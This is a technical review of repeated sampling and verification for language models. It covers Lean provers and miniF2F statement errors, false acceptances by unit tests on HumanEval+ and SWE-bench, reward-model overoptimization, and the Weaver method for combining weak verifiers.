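Comparisons within one family of models are a better test of whether extra attempts can replace size, because the training is similar. Pythagoras-Prover-4B needed 2,048 attempts to reach the 89.8% that the 32-billion-parameter version reached in 32. The smaller model is an eighth of the size and made 64 times the attempts, so it used roughly eight times the inference compute if the proofs are equally long. The compute ratio is the same for Goedel-Prover-V2, whose 8-billion-parameter version took 1,024 attempts to come within 0.2 points of what the 32-billion-parameter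 version achieved in 32. Stopping at the first accepted proof would save a lot of compute on easy problems but none on unsolved ones, which use up the whole budget. On miniF2F, then, a smaller model can match a larger one from the same family with enough attempts, but it uses more compute.

Much of the 4-billion-parameter model's training data came from larger models. Leang and colleagues took problems from public collections and used an existing model to translate them into Lean. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B then wrote two proofs of each problem, and the team kept only those that Lean accepted. In the first batch, 239,824 of 852,641 problems passed. When a problem's proofs failed, Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B wrote easier versions to try instead. The small model then trained on more problems, with a reward for each proof Lean accepted. In the last stage, it trained on its own proofs, because training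 it on those of its 32-billion-parameter sibling had been unstable.

Lean was most useful here before the test, when it filtered out a larger model's incorrect proofs so that the rest could serve as reliable training data. This is a second way verification can help small models catch up, but it requires a capable model to write the proofs.

Other provers were also trained partly on the output of language models. Goedel-Prover-V2 learned partly from easier and harder problems that a language model had written. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) taught two existing 7-billion-parameter provers to correct themselves, using failed proofs that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten and Lean had then accepted. One of them then solved about as many miniF2F problems in 128 attempts as it had previously solved in 1,024. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied more on its own scale. Kripner and Straka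 describe its training as reinforcement learning on a large set of formal proofs, with the model generating more training material for itself, and note that its compute budget is undisclosed.

NanoProof shows what a prover can achieve with little compute and no proofs from a larger model. Kripner and Straka trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on mathematical web text and 258,000 human-written proof steps from Mathlib. The model then practised on about 97,000 theorem statements from a public dataset and learned from the proofs it found. The supervised training took 16 hours on four GPUs, and the practice took 45 hours on eight. The final model solved 50.8% of miniF2F in 16 attempts, each a search of up to 512 steps.

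The NanoProof run and its final evaluation used about 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP, which its developers estimate is some 63,000 times less than AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's olympiad system. Their count excludes preliminary experiments and the compute used to produce the theorem statements. NanoProof does not reach the level of PutnamBench or the International Mathematical Olympiad. Stronger small provers usually start from a general model that someone else has already trained. Training the model that BFS-Prover started from took about 2,000 times as much compute as the NanoProof run. Pythagoras-Prover also builds on a pretrained Qwen model, so its low training cost excludes the large expense of pretraining.

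### When the formal statement is wrong

If a problem asks about all real numbers but its Lean version covers only the non-negative ones, a valid proof of the Lean version does not solve the problem. Details of the language can also make the two versions differ. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a statement that uses the wrong type of number can be true in Lean but false on paper.

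In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) checked all 488 miniF2F problems and found that the formal and informal versions differed for more than half. Some formal versions left out part of the goal, added a helpful assumption or included the answer a contestant would have to find. Sixteen formal versions were impossible to prove, for reasons such as a missing bracket. The team corrected more than 300 formal statements.

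It then tested complete pipelines, in which one model translates the English problem into Lean and another proves the translated statement. Earlier work had reported 97% accuracy for translation and 69% for proving, but a pipeline of such models solved only about 36% of the original problems. Lean's acceptance also overstated the success of a stronger pair, the Kimina translator with Goedel-Prover-V2. Lean accepted a proof for 77.5% of the test problems, but only 49.2% had a proof that human graders credited as solving the original problem, so more than a third of the accepted proofs did not count.

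Most of that gap came from errors in the benchmark's statements. With the statements corrected, the same pair had 74.2% accepted and 69.7% credited. Small and large provers work from the same formal statements, so these errors affect comparisons between them less than claims about how many competition problems either can solve.

Translations also need to be checked, usually by another language model. For one translator, Herald, an automated judge approved translations of 97.5% of the test problems, while human experts approved 62.7%. When a user starts with a problem in English, the false acceptance rate therefore depends largely on the translation check, however reliable Lean may be.

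### Research proofs from frontier models

The best-known machine-checked discoveries of 2026 came from frontier laboratories' internal models. In August, according to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's then unreleased Astra model made ten advances in mathematics. The same month, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described how an unreleased version of Claude had improved a longstanding bound on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Anyone can download Lean, so if verification were the main obstacle, small models should be producing new mathematics too.

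In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting true-or-false variables so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves three variables. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) covered OpenAI's proof in "The Exponential Time Refutation", a post on *Computational Complexity*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 without human input, and the result has a Lean formalisation.

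Even here, someone had to check that the formal statement matched the intended result. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that OpenAI's Lean statement correctly expresses the result, but with a weaker bound on the running time than the paper's. The weaker bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm behind the paper's main bound amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, so the discovery has no direct practical use.

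Cost does not explain why this list has no small models. Claude's search for the core algorithm produced 14 million output tokens. At the $0.50 per million tokens that Acharya and colleagues paid for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model could produce that much text for $7, or a thousand times as much for $7,000.

The most likely explanation is that the smaller models almost never produce the key idea, so Lean has no correct proof to accept. The benchmark results fit this. Small open provers solve about nine in ten high-school competition problems but only about one in seven on PutnamBench, even with 2,048 attempts. Different provers also tend to fail on the same problems. Leang and colleagues found that 22 of the 244 miniF2F test problems went unsolved by all four of the Pythagoras and Goedel models they compared, and half of these came from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

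But nobody has measured a small model's coverage on the research problems themselves, so whether one could reproduce such a result is unknown. The closest to a direct comparison is informal and involves a large model. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recalls trying GPT-5.5 on a problem he left open in 2016. The model made little progress, and about a month later OpenAI had a proof. One trial is little evidence of what thousands of attempts would achieve.

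The frontier models' success rates are also unclear. OpenAI said that each of its ten August results cost under $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. The laboratories may also have tried harder. Their staff chose the problems, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that employees helped write the manuscripts and formalise the proofs.

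Formalisation is a further obstacle for small models. Benchmark problems are already written in Lean, but in research someone has to define the objects and state the theorem before Lean can check a proof. The proof may also depend on theory that no library yet contains. Anthropic reported that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days in August to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 13 million lines of Lean and included 29,511 theorems. A small model might therefore have the right idea and still be unable to formalise it.

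A fair test would separate these explanations by giving small models a research theorem already stated in Lean, the definitions it needs, and many attempts. The models would also have to predate the published proof, or they might reproduce it from their training data.

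## Incomplete unit tests: the accuracy ceiling found on HumanEval+

Unit tests accept wrong answers far more often than Lean does, and Stroebl and colleagues measured how much this limits repeated sampling. They had each model attempt short Python tasks many times, selected answers with ordinary tests, and then graded those answers with a much larger set of tests not used in the selection.

The tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of simple programming problems. Their extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, have many more tests (about 80 times as many for HumanEval). The original tests acted as the verifier, and a program counted as correct only if it also passed the extended ones. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. The models ranged from small open ones, such as Vicuna 7B, to GPT-4o.

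The weaker a model was on a single attempt, the more often its accepted programs were wrong. For many of the models, accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's unfiltered first attempts, and more sampling can't close that gap. The comparison also favors the weak models, because it leaves out tasks on which none of their programs passed. Command Light, a small model from Cohere, had no passing program for a substantial share of HumanEval tasks, even after 1,000 attempts at each.

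The wrong programs mostly failed on inputs that the original tests didn't include. In a task that asks for the positive numbers in a list, CodeGen-6B's program also rounded each number down to a whole number, which made no difference in the original tests because they used only whole numbers. Code Llama 7B wrote a function that sorts number words but loses duplicates. Other programs failed on empty inputs or ran too slowly on large ones. Some of these failures are debatable because HumanEval doesn't always specify what a function should do with an empty list.

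A minority of poorly tested tasks accounted for most of the incorrect programs that were accepted. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, less than 90% of accepted programs were correct, and the gap between weak and strong models was wider on these tasks. The team had already dropped 14 HumanEval tasks and 57 MBPP tasks where the extended tests seemed faulty or contradicted the original ones.

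### How reliable the tests have to be

On a single problem, an attempt is both correct and accepted with probability ps, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that an accepted answer is correct:

odds = p/(1 − p) × s/f.

A strong model with single-attempt accuracy A has odds of A/(1 − A). For the weak model's accepted answers to match it, f can be at most

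s × p/(1 − p) × (1 − A)/A.

Suppose the strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept every correct program. To match it, a weak model that is right 30% of the time needs tests that accept at most 4.8% of its wrong programs. If the weak model is right only 1% of the time, the tests have to be almost as reliable as a proof checker, accepting at most 0.11% of its wrong programs, or about one in 900.

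The number of attempts does not appear in these formulas. A new attempt comes from the same model and faces the same tests, so correct and wrong programs pass in the same proportion as before. Iyengar derives the probability that a user who makes N attempts, and picks at random among the accepted ones, ends up with a correct answer:

(ps/q) × [1 − (1 − q)^N], where q = ps + (1 − p)f.

Here q is the probability that the tests accept any one attempt. As N grows, the part in square brackets approaches one, so the user almost certainly has something to submit. The first part, ps/q, is the accuracy ceiling, and N has no effect on it.

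The ceiling hardly matters with few attempts. Iyengar shows that incomplete tests lower accuracy by at most N × f over N attempts, compared with tests that never accept a wrong answer. With ten attempts and f at 0.1%, the loss is at most one percentage point.

### Why later acceptances are less reliable

Across a whole benchmark, results are worse than the single-problem formula suggests. Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, even though each attempt is independent of the ones before. This happens because easy tasks usually get an accepted program within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where more of the programs are wrong.

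They illustrate this with a simplified model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. The model is right on 87% of attempts at easy tasks, which make up 58% of the benchmark, and on 13% of attempts at the rest. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. If the user stops at the first program that passes, these values imply the following:

| Attempt | Hard tasks among those still open | Wrong programs among those accepted |
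|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 16% |
| Second | 83% | 42% |
| Third | 97% | 58% |
| Much later | nearly 100% | 63% |

A user who makes one attempt per task gets an accepted program for 67% of tasks, and 84% of those programs are correct. If the user instead keeps sampling until a program passes, every task gets an accepted program, but only 72% of them are correct. The extra attempts raise the share of tasks solved from 56% to 72%, but they also raise the share with an accepted but wrong program from 11% to 28%.

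### The best number of attempts when errors cost something

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program does. Stroebl and colleagues tested this with four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. A correct accepted program earned one point, a task with no accepted program earned nothing, and a wrong accepted program lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points. Computation carried no penalty. They had 200 programs per task from each model and averaged the results over 1,000 random orderings.

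When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models. If the penalty is high enough, the best number is zero. In the simplified model above, a second attempt has a 26% chance of producing an accepted correct program and a 19% chance of producing an accepted wrong one, so it is worth making only if the penalty is less than about 1.4 times the benefit. For the first attempt, the limit is about five times the benefit.

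For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of wrong programs among the accepted ones rose steeply with more attempts. It rose much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, so their best number of attempts was much higher, especially when errors carried a small penalty. The team could not explain this difference between model families.

The experiment also doesn't establish how much harm a wrong program does. A bug in security software may do far more harm than a working program does good, while a bug in a throwaway script may hardly matter. The team studied only programming, did not examine how prompts or earlier exposure to the benchmarks affected the results, and gave every model the same human-written tests.

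### Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch

Researchers use "false positive rate" for two different quantities. Stroebl and colleagues report the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is lower for stronger models. Iyengar reanalysed the same HumanEval programs and calculated f, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. f rises with model accuracy, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across 17 models.

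The two findings are compatible because strong models write few wrong programs. Suppose a model with f at 1.5% is right on 10% of attempts and a model with f at 31% is right on 90%. By the odds formula, 88% of the first model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 97% of the second's.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) suggests a reason, based on experiments in which language models checked written reasoning. Reasoning written by weak models had surface errors, such as contradictions, that were easy to spot. Strong models tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. The same probably happens with code, since a program that crashes fails almost any test, while one that mishandles a rare input passes most of them.

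This helps weak models a little, because a value of f measured on a strong model's mistakes is too pessimistic for them. It also means a user who switches to a stronger model has to measure f again. For trained scorers, Iyengar found that adjusting the passing score for each model removed the difference, but unit tests have no passing score to adjust.

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the small, specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct had a lower false positive rate than Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a general model with almost fifty times as many parameters. Size is therefore not the only influence on the rate, and a small specialised model's accepted answers may be more reliable than its size suggests. The gap between automatic and manual grading persisted at every number of samples, as expected from the ceiling argument.

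### Wrong patches that pass SWE-bench

HumanEval's functions are short and artificial, so they are weak evidence of how well tests work in real software projects. Several audits of SWE-bench have examined this by checking whether patches (proposed edits to a project's code) that pass its tests fix the issue.

The first audits found that inadequate tests had let wrong patches count as successes, but gave different estimates of how often. In 2024, Aleithan and colleagues reviewed patches by an agent running GPT-4. According to *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), they judged 31.1% of the successful patches suspicious because of inadequate tests. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports that the same audit found 12.75% of the 251 patches incorrect. In 2025, the UTBoost project had a language model write extra tests and found 345 wrong patches that had counted as successes.

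Part of the cause was that SWE-bench ran only the test files that the original human fix had changed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that leaving out the project's other tests notably inflated scores, but also that some patches passed all the developers' tests and were still wrong. Many of these patches changed the program's behaviour beyond the fix itself.

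In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) carried out a much larger audit. They collected 11,041 patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, all written by the 30 top-ranked agents, and ran them against stronger tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

GPT-5 first wrote new tests for the parts of the program that the correct patch affects. It then wrote subtly wrong versions of that patch that still passed, and added tests to catch them. One issue requires Django, a web framework, to give another program a database password as text. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches that never converted the password had passed.

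Such tests can also reject good patches. A manual review found that for 53 of the 500 issues, the new tests required details of the reference patch that a valid fix might not share. Yu and colleagues corrected these tests before reporting their main figures. With those issues excluded, the share of rejected patches is 15.2%. The team also read 100 of the rejected patches and classified 47 as having faulty logic and 35 as incomplete fixes.

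SWE-bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench, has harder and longer tasks in several programming languages, but its tests are no better. On 150 of its tasks, stronger tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

A patch can work and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the reviewers' inconsistency, as they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had already merged.

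Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, but others were rejected only for poor style. METR also notes that the agents could not revise their work after feedback, which human developers usually do, so the result does not measure what the agents could achieve. Stroebl and colleagues had found a related pattern on HumanEval, where programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones were also worse at following instructions about naming, comments and line length.

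Audits have also found many tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI examined the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected working solutions (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It stopped using the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later withdrew that recommendation after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken as well (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). Insufficient testing was the main fault in 4.1% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks according to OpenAI's AI-assisted review, and in 9.4% according to human engineers.

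Tests that reject correct patches increase the number of attempts needed and can also make an accepted patch less likely to be correct. The odds formula contains the factor s/f, so if tests reject half of the correct patches and accept as many wrong ones as before, the odds that an accepted patch is correct fall by half.

### Better tests, and tests written by models

Improving the tests is the obvious response to the ceiling, and one comparison suggests how much it could help. In May 2026, Datacurve, which had built the rival benchmark DeepSWE, drew 30 tasks from it and 30 from SWE-bench Pro, then ran ten model configurations on them three times. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones, while DeepSWE's accepted 0.3% and rejected 1.1%. The exact figures are uncertain because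 Datacurve had an interest in the outcome and a language model decided which solutions were correct. DeepSWE's advantage is still plausible because, according to Epoch AI, people wrote its tests by hand to check what a program does instead of how it does it.

Writing good tests requires knowing the right behaviour. Yu and colleagues spent only $4.98 for each issue whose tests they strengthened, but they started from a correct patch, which a programmer with a new bug doesn't have. Identifying wrong patches is also error-prone. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used language models to find wrong patches that passed the tests of SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks, and turned the inputs that exposed them into 493 new tests. When two of its authors each reviewed 15 of the supposedly wrong patches, one agreed that 10 were wrong and the other that 12 were.

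Stroebl and colleagues left open how the ceiling would change if models wrote the tests themselves. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the data to estimate this in *SWEPatchTest*. They had coding agents write tests for 619 tasks from real projects and ran the tests on 82,579 patches, which they had labelled correct or wrong using the official tests. They first removed tasks whose official tests seemed weak or too strict.

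For each set of tests, the odds formula gives the single-attempt accuracy at which a model's accepted patches would be 90% correct:

| Tests | Wrong patches accepted (f) | Correct patches accepted (s) | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE's own | 0.3% | 98.9% | 3% |
| SWE-bench Pro's own | 8.5% | 76.0% | 50% |
| Written by Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 66.8% | 66% |
| Written by GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.4% | 50.2% | 67% |
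| Written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 16.3% | 62.2% | 70% |

The last column is a rough guide, because the rates are averages over tasks and the two studies used different patches. For the three sets written by models, f also includes runs with no clear verdict, so it is somewhat too high. Lu and colleagues had also removed the issues that were easiest to reproduce. The differences are still large. With DeepSWE's tests, a model that solves 3% of tasks could deliver patches as reliable as those of a model that solves 90%. With tests written by some of the best models of 2026, a model would have to solve about two thirds of tasks unaided to match that, which is too many for a weak model.

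One generated test in the study was both too lenient and too strict. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote it for an issue in Caddy, a web server, about a setting that should accept several network addresses. The test correctly failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference fix. But it didn't check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, and it required an error message for an empty setting, which the issue doesn't mention. It accepted about half of the correct patches and rejected about two thirds of the wrong ones.

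Training may improve such tests. After Lu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples of good test-writing, the share of tasks for which its tests classified every patch correctly roughly tripled. The model also became better at fixing bugs itself. The best agent in the study, GPT-5.6 Sol, classified every patch correctly on only 9.2% of tasks.

### Abstention and repair

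A user can also deliver fewer answers. In the simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B, giving up after one attempt raises the accuracy of delivered programs from 72% to 84% but leaves a third of the tasks unanswered. A stricter verifier has a similar drawback. Iyengar studied a coding agent whose patches a verifier model scored. With one patch per issue, rejecting every patch that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier discarded correct patches and the agent had no second attempt.

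Someone who needs an answer to every task can send doubtful answers to a better but more expensive check, such as a human reviewer. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) analyses policies that accept some answers based on the cheap check, reject others and send the rest to the expensive one. Keeping both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections rare may require using the expensive check often, so the saving depends on how well the cheap check separates clear cases from doubtful ones.

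When a model repairs a program after a failed test, the feedback raises p for the next attempt, as Lean's error messages do, and so raises the ceiling. But this doesn't help with a wrong program that has already passed, because there is no failed test to learn from. Finding those mistakes takes new tests or a separate reviewer, and a model acting as reviewer may flag correct code as wrong. Stroebl and colleagues did not test any method of improving programs after they had passed.

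### Current models

The odds formula holds for any model, but its inputs have changed since 2024. The strongest model Stroebl and colleagues tested was GPT-4o. Iyengar's 2026 analysis used the same HumanEval programs, so it confirms the pattern but doesn't show whether it holds for newer models.

The ceiling now matters much less on short programs, because many cheap models are right on most first attempts. If a model is right 90% of the time, tests that accept half of its wrong programs still leave about 95% of the accepted ones correct. Good tests also help, as Yang and colleagues found with the example tests in contest problems. Iyengar ran 80,403 older contest programs against such tests. The tests accepted no wrong programs on most problems but a large share of them on a few, so the ceiling affects only some contest problems.

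Incomplete tests still matter in real software projects, even for strong models. The agents in Yu and colleagues' audit led the SWE-bench Verified ranking at the end of 2025, yet 15% to 20% of their accepted patches were wrong. Higher-scoring agents were not consistently more reliable. The top agent lost 16.6 points under the stronger tests, while the second lost 12.0. These agents and the models in METR's study are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

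The evidence on test-writing is more recent and discouraging for weak models. If a model fixes one issue in ten and relies on tests as good as those Claude Opus 5 writes, only about a third of the patches that pass will be correct, however many patches it writes.

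## Combining many unreliable verifiers: the Weaver experiment

Unit tests and proof checkers need a program or a formal proof to check. A physics question in plain English has neither, so a user with 100 answers to it needs another way to find a correct one. One option is to train a model to recognise correct answers. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, using versions of GPT-3 with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. The paper also introduced the GSM8K word problems.

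The researchers trained a generator on about 7,500 problems, had it write 100 solutions to each, and labelled every solution by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model to predict these labels. On new problems, best-of-n with 100 solutions and 6-billion-parameter models in both roles did slightly better than a single answer from a 175-billion-parameter model trained on the same problems. They estimated that the gain roughly equalled that of a 30-fold increase in model size. However, generating 100 solutions with the small model takes over three times the compute of generating one with the large model, and scoring them roughly doubles that.

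A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the verifiers often relied on coarse cues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly. Accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell, perhaps because a longer search turns up wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. Taking a vote among several of the top-ranked solutions to choose the final answer helped.

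### Why a harder search can give worse answers

With an imperfect scorer, a few very persuasive wrong answers can be enough to make best-of-n get worse as attempts increase. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct, 79% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 1% are wrong but very persuasive. The scorer ranks the persuasive answers first, the correct ones next and the ordinary wrong ones last. Given one correct and one wrong answer, it scores the correct one higher almost 99% of the time.

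Best-of-n then succeeds if the n answers include a correct one and no persuasive one, which has probability

0.99^n − 0.79^n.

Best-of-n selects a correct answer 20% of the time with one attempt and 83% with 14, but only 37% with 100 and 2% with 400. Accuracy falls because a large sample almost always contains a persuasive wrong answer, which best-of-n then picks.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect for reward models, which are scorers usually trained on people's choices between two answers. Human ratings were too expensive, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the truth. The team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences, then selected answers with a small model and graded them with the large one. As n grew, the large model's score rose and then fell.

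For best-of-n, the true score followed

R = d(α − βd), with d² = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the scorer. The team chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). Because d grows very slowly with n, the score declines more gently than in the example above. If the peak came at about 150 answers, then under the formula the score would return to its starting point only at about 24 million answers. Larger scorers and more training data gave better results.

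Gao and colleagues show that if a scorer's errors were independent of the true score and both followed bell curves, the true score would keep rising with the measured one, only more slowly. The decline must therefore have come from errors of some other form, such as a few answers that the scorer greatly overrated. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall appears when developers train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

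### How Weaver combines its verifiers

One verifier may give a low score to a wrong answer that another scores highly, which is a reason to use several. But verifiers differ greatly in quality, and finding out which to trust normally takes many labelled answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2026) describes Weaver, a system that estimates each verifier's reliability mostly from how often it agrees with the others.

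In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and 33 verifiers rated every answer. Some verifiers were reward models, and others were general models prompted to judge whether an answer was correct. The team used known correct answers for only about 1% of the questions, or five to ten per benchmark. It used them to estimate p, the share of the generator's answers that are correct, and to help set the score above which each verifier counts as accepting an answer. Weaver then dropped verifiers that accepted or rejected nearly every answer, unless the generator's answers were mostly right or mostly wrong.

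Each remaining verifier i has an unknown true acceptance rate s_i and false acceptance rate f_i. If the verifiers' errors are independent, then

P(i accepts) = p s_i + (1 − p) f_i,

P(i and j both accept) = p s_i s_j + (1 − p) f_i f_j.

Weaver can estimate the probabilities on the left by counting, without knowing which answers are correct. It then searches for the acceptance rates that best fit these counts over all pairs of verifiers.

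For example, suppose half of the answers are correct and two verifiers each accept half of them. If both were guessing, they would both accept 25% of answers. If each accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, they both accept 34%, so agreement beyond chance is evidence of accuracy. But two verifiers that accepted 20% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones would also both accept 34%, so the method has to assume that most verifiers are better than chance.

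Finally, Weaver applies the odds formula once for each verifier. An acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by s_i/f_i, and a rejection multiplies them by (1 − s_i)/(1 − f_i). Weaver returns the answer with the highest resulting odds.

### Results on four benchmarks

The team tested Weaver on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on three sets of mostly scientific and academic questions:

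| Method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, one answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| Top reward model on a public ranking | 78.2% | 49.7% | 86.0% | 77.0% | 72.7% |
| Plain average of the top ten | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
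| o3-mini, one answer | 94.4% | 74.0% | 92.2% | 86.0% | 86.7% |
| Perfect selection from the 100 answers | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver scored 19.3 points higher than a single answer, and perfect selection would have scored 23.5 points higher. It was ahead of o3-mini on two benchmarks and behind on the other two. OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, and newer models have since overtaken it, so Weaver matched a past frontier model.

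Much of the gain came from finding out which verifiers to trust. The single best reward model for MATH500, chosen with hindsight, scored 94.4%, higher than Weaver. Combining verifiers helped more on GPQA and MMLU Pro, where the best single reward model reached 58.4% and 81.8%, well below Weaver's 72.1% and 90.2%.

The amount of labelled data Weaver needs is less clear. One test in the paper's appendix gives an average of 79.0% with fixed thresholds, 84.5% with labels for 1% of questions and 87.5% with labels for 5%. Another gives 87.5% with labels for only 1%. Even 5% is a few dozen questions per benchmark, but the labelled questions came from the benchmark itself, so a user with a different kind of question would need new labels.

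The same method also raised the average accuracy of a much smaller generator, Llama 3.1 8B, from 47.2% to 70.0%, using no verifier above 8 billion parameters. The result was slightly above the accuracy of a single answer from the 70-billion-parameter model. Perfect selection would have given 97.4%, but guessing inflates that figure. On GPQA, where questions have four options, the small model was right on only 28.3% of attempts, barely better than chance. But its 100 attempts included the correct option for 95.2% of questions, compared with 81.0% for the larger model, which varied its answers less.

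### When verifiers make the same mistakes

Suppose three verifiers each accept 60% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so that one acceptance doubles the odds that an answer is correct. If their errors are independent, three acceptances multiply the odds by eight, and an answer that started with even odds is then 89% likely to be correct. If the three always make the same errors, the second and third acceptances add no information and the probability is only 67%.

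Weaver assumes that, once an answer's correctness is known, one verifier's verdict gives no further information about another's. Because Weaver only has to rank answers, overconfidence does no harm if it affects all answers equally. But a group of similar verifiers can distort the ranking if it outweighs better evidence.

Suppose five verifiers have the acceptance rates above, and three of them always give the same verdict. Those three accept answer A and reject answer B, while the other two reject A and accept B. Weaver would treat all five as independent, multiplying A's odds by 2.6 and B's by 0.75, and so rank A higher. Counting the three identical verdicts only once multiplies A's odds by 0.65 and B's by 2.3, which makes B the better choice.

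Shared errors can also distort the estimated acceptance rates, because verifiers that make the same mistakes agree more often and may look more accurate than they are.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average correlation of only about 0.03 between different verifiers' scores. This low average is weak evidence of independence because it can hide small groups that agree closely, and it doesn't isolate the cases where verifiers are wrong. There is some reason to expect such groups, since nine of the 14 smallest reward models they list have "Llama" in their names. The generator was also a Llama model.

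The team found dependencies between verifiers, which its thresholds and filtering reduced. It also found that each additional verifier helped less than the one before, which it attributed to shared biases on hard questions. Combining different models worked better than using several prompts with the same model. On GPQA, scoring answers with five prompts lowered the best reward model's result from 58.4% to 55.3%, while the five most accurate reward models together reached 64.1%.

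### Better selection or better proposals

Even an ensemble of independent verifiers is limited by what the generator produces. In *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) analyse how the generator and a verifier that accepts or rejects answers together limit accuracy. Their measure of coverage, β, caps how far selection can shift the distribution of answers away from the generator's own. If a model is right 5% of the time, always returning a correct answer means making correct answers 20 times as common, which requires a β of at least 20. With a β of 5, even a perfect verifier could reach only 49% accuracy. Best-of-n has a similar limit, since n attempts can't make any answer more than n times as common.

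Once β is large enough, accuracy settles at the same ceiling as with incomplete tests. This ceiling depends on p and the verifier's acceptance rates. Mukherjee and colleagues found the predicted plateau in experiments with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, and the larger model came closer to perfect accuracy.

A verifier can raise p itself if it guides the generator while an answer is still being written. Beam search, a common way to do this, keeps only the highest-scoring partial solutions at each step. If the scorer is unreliable, all of them may contain the same mistake. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) propose accepting or rejecting each step at random instead, with probabilities based on two scores. One estimates whether the step is correct, and the other whether the solution is likely to succeed from there. Both are needed because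 a step that merely restates the problem is correct but makes no progress.

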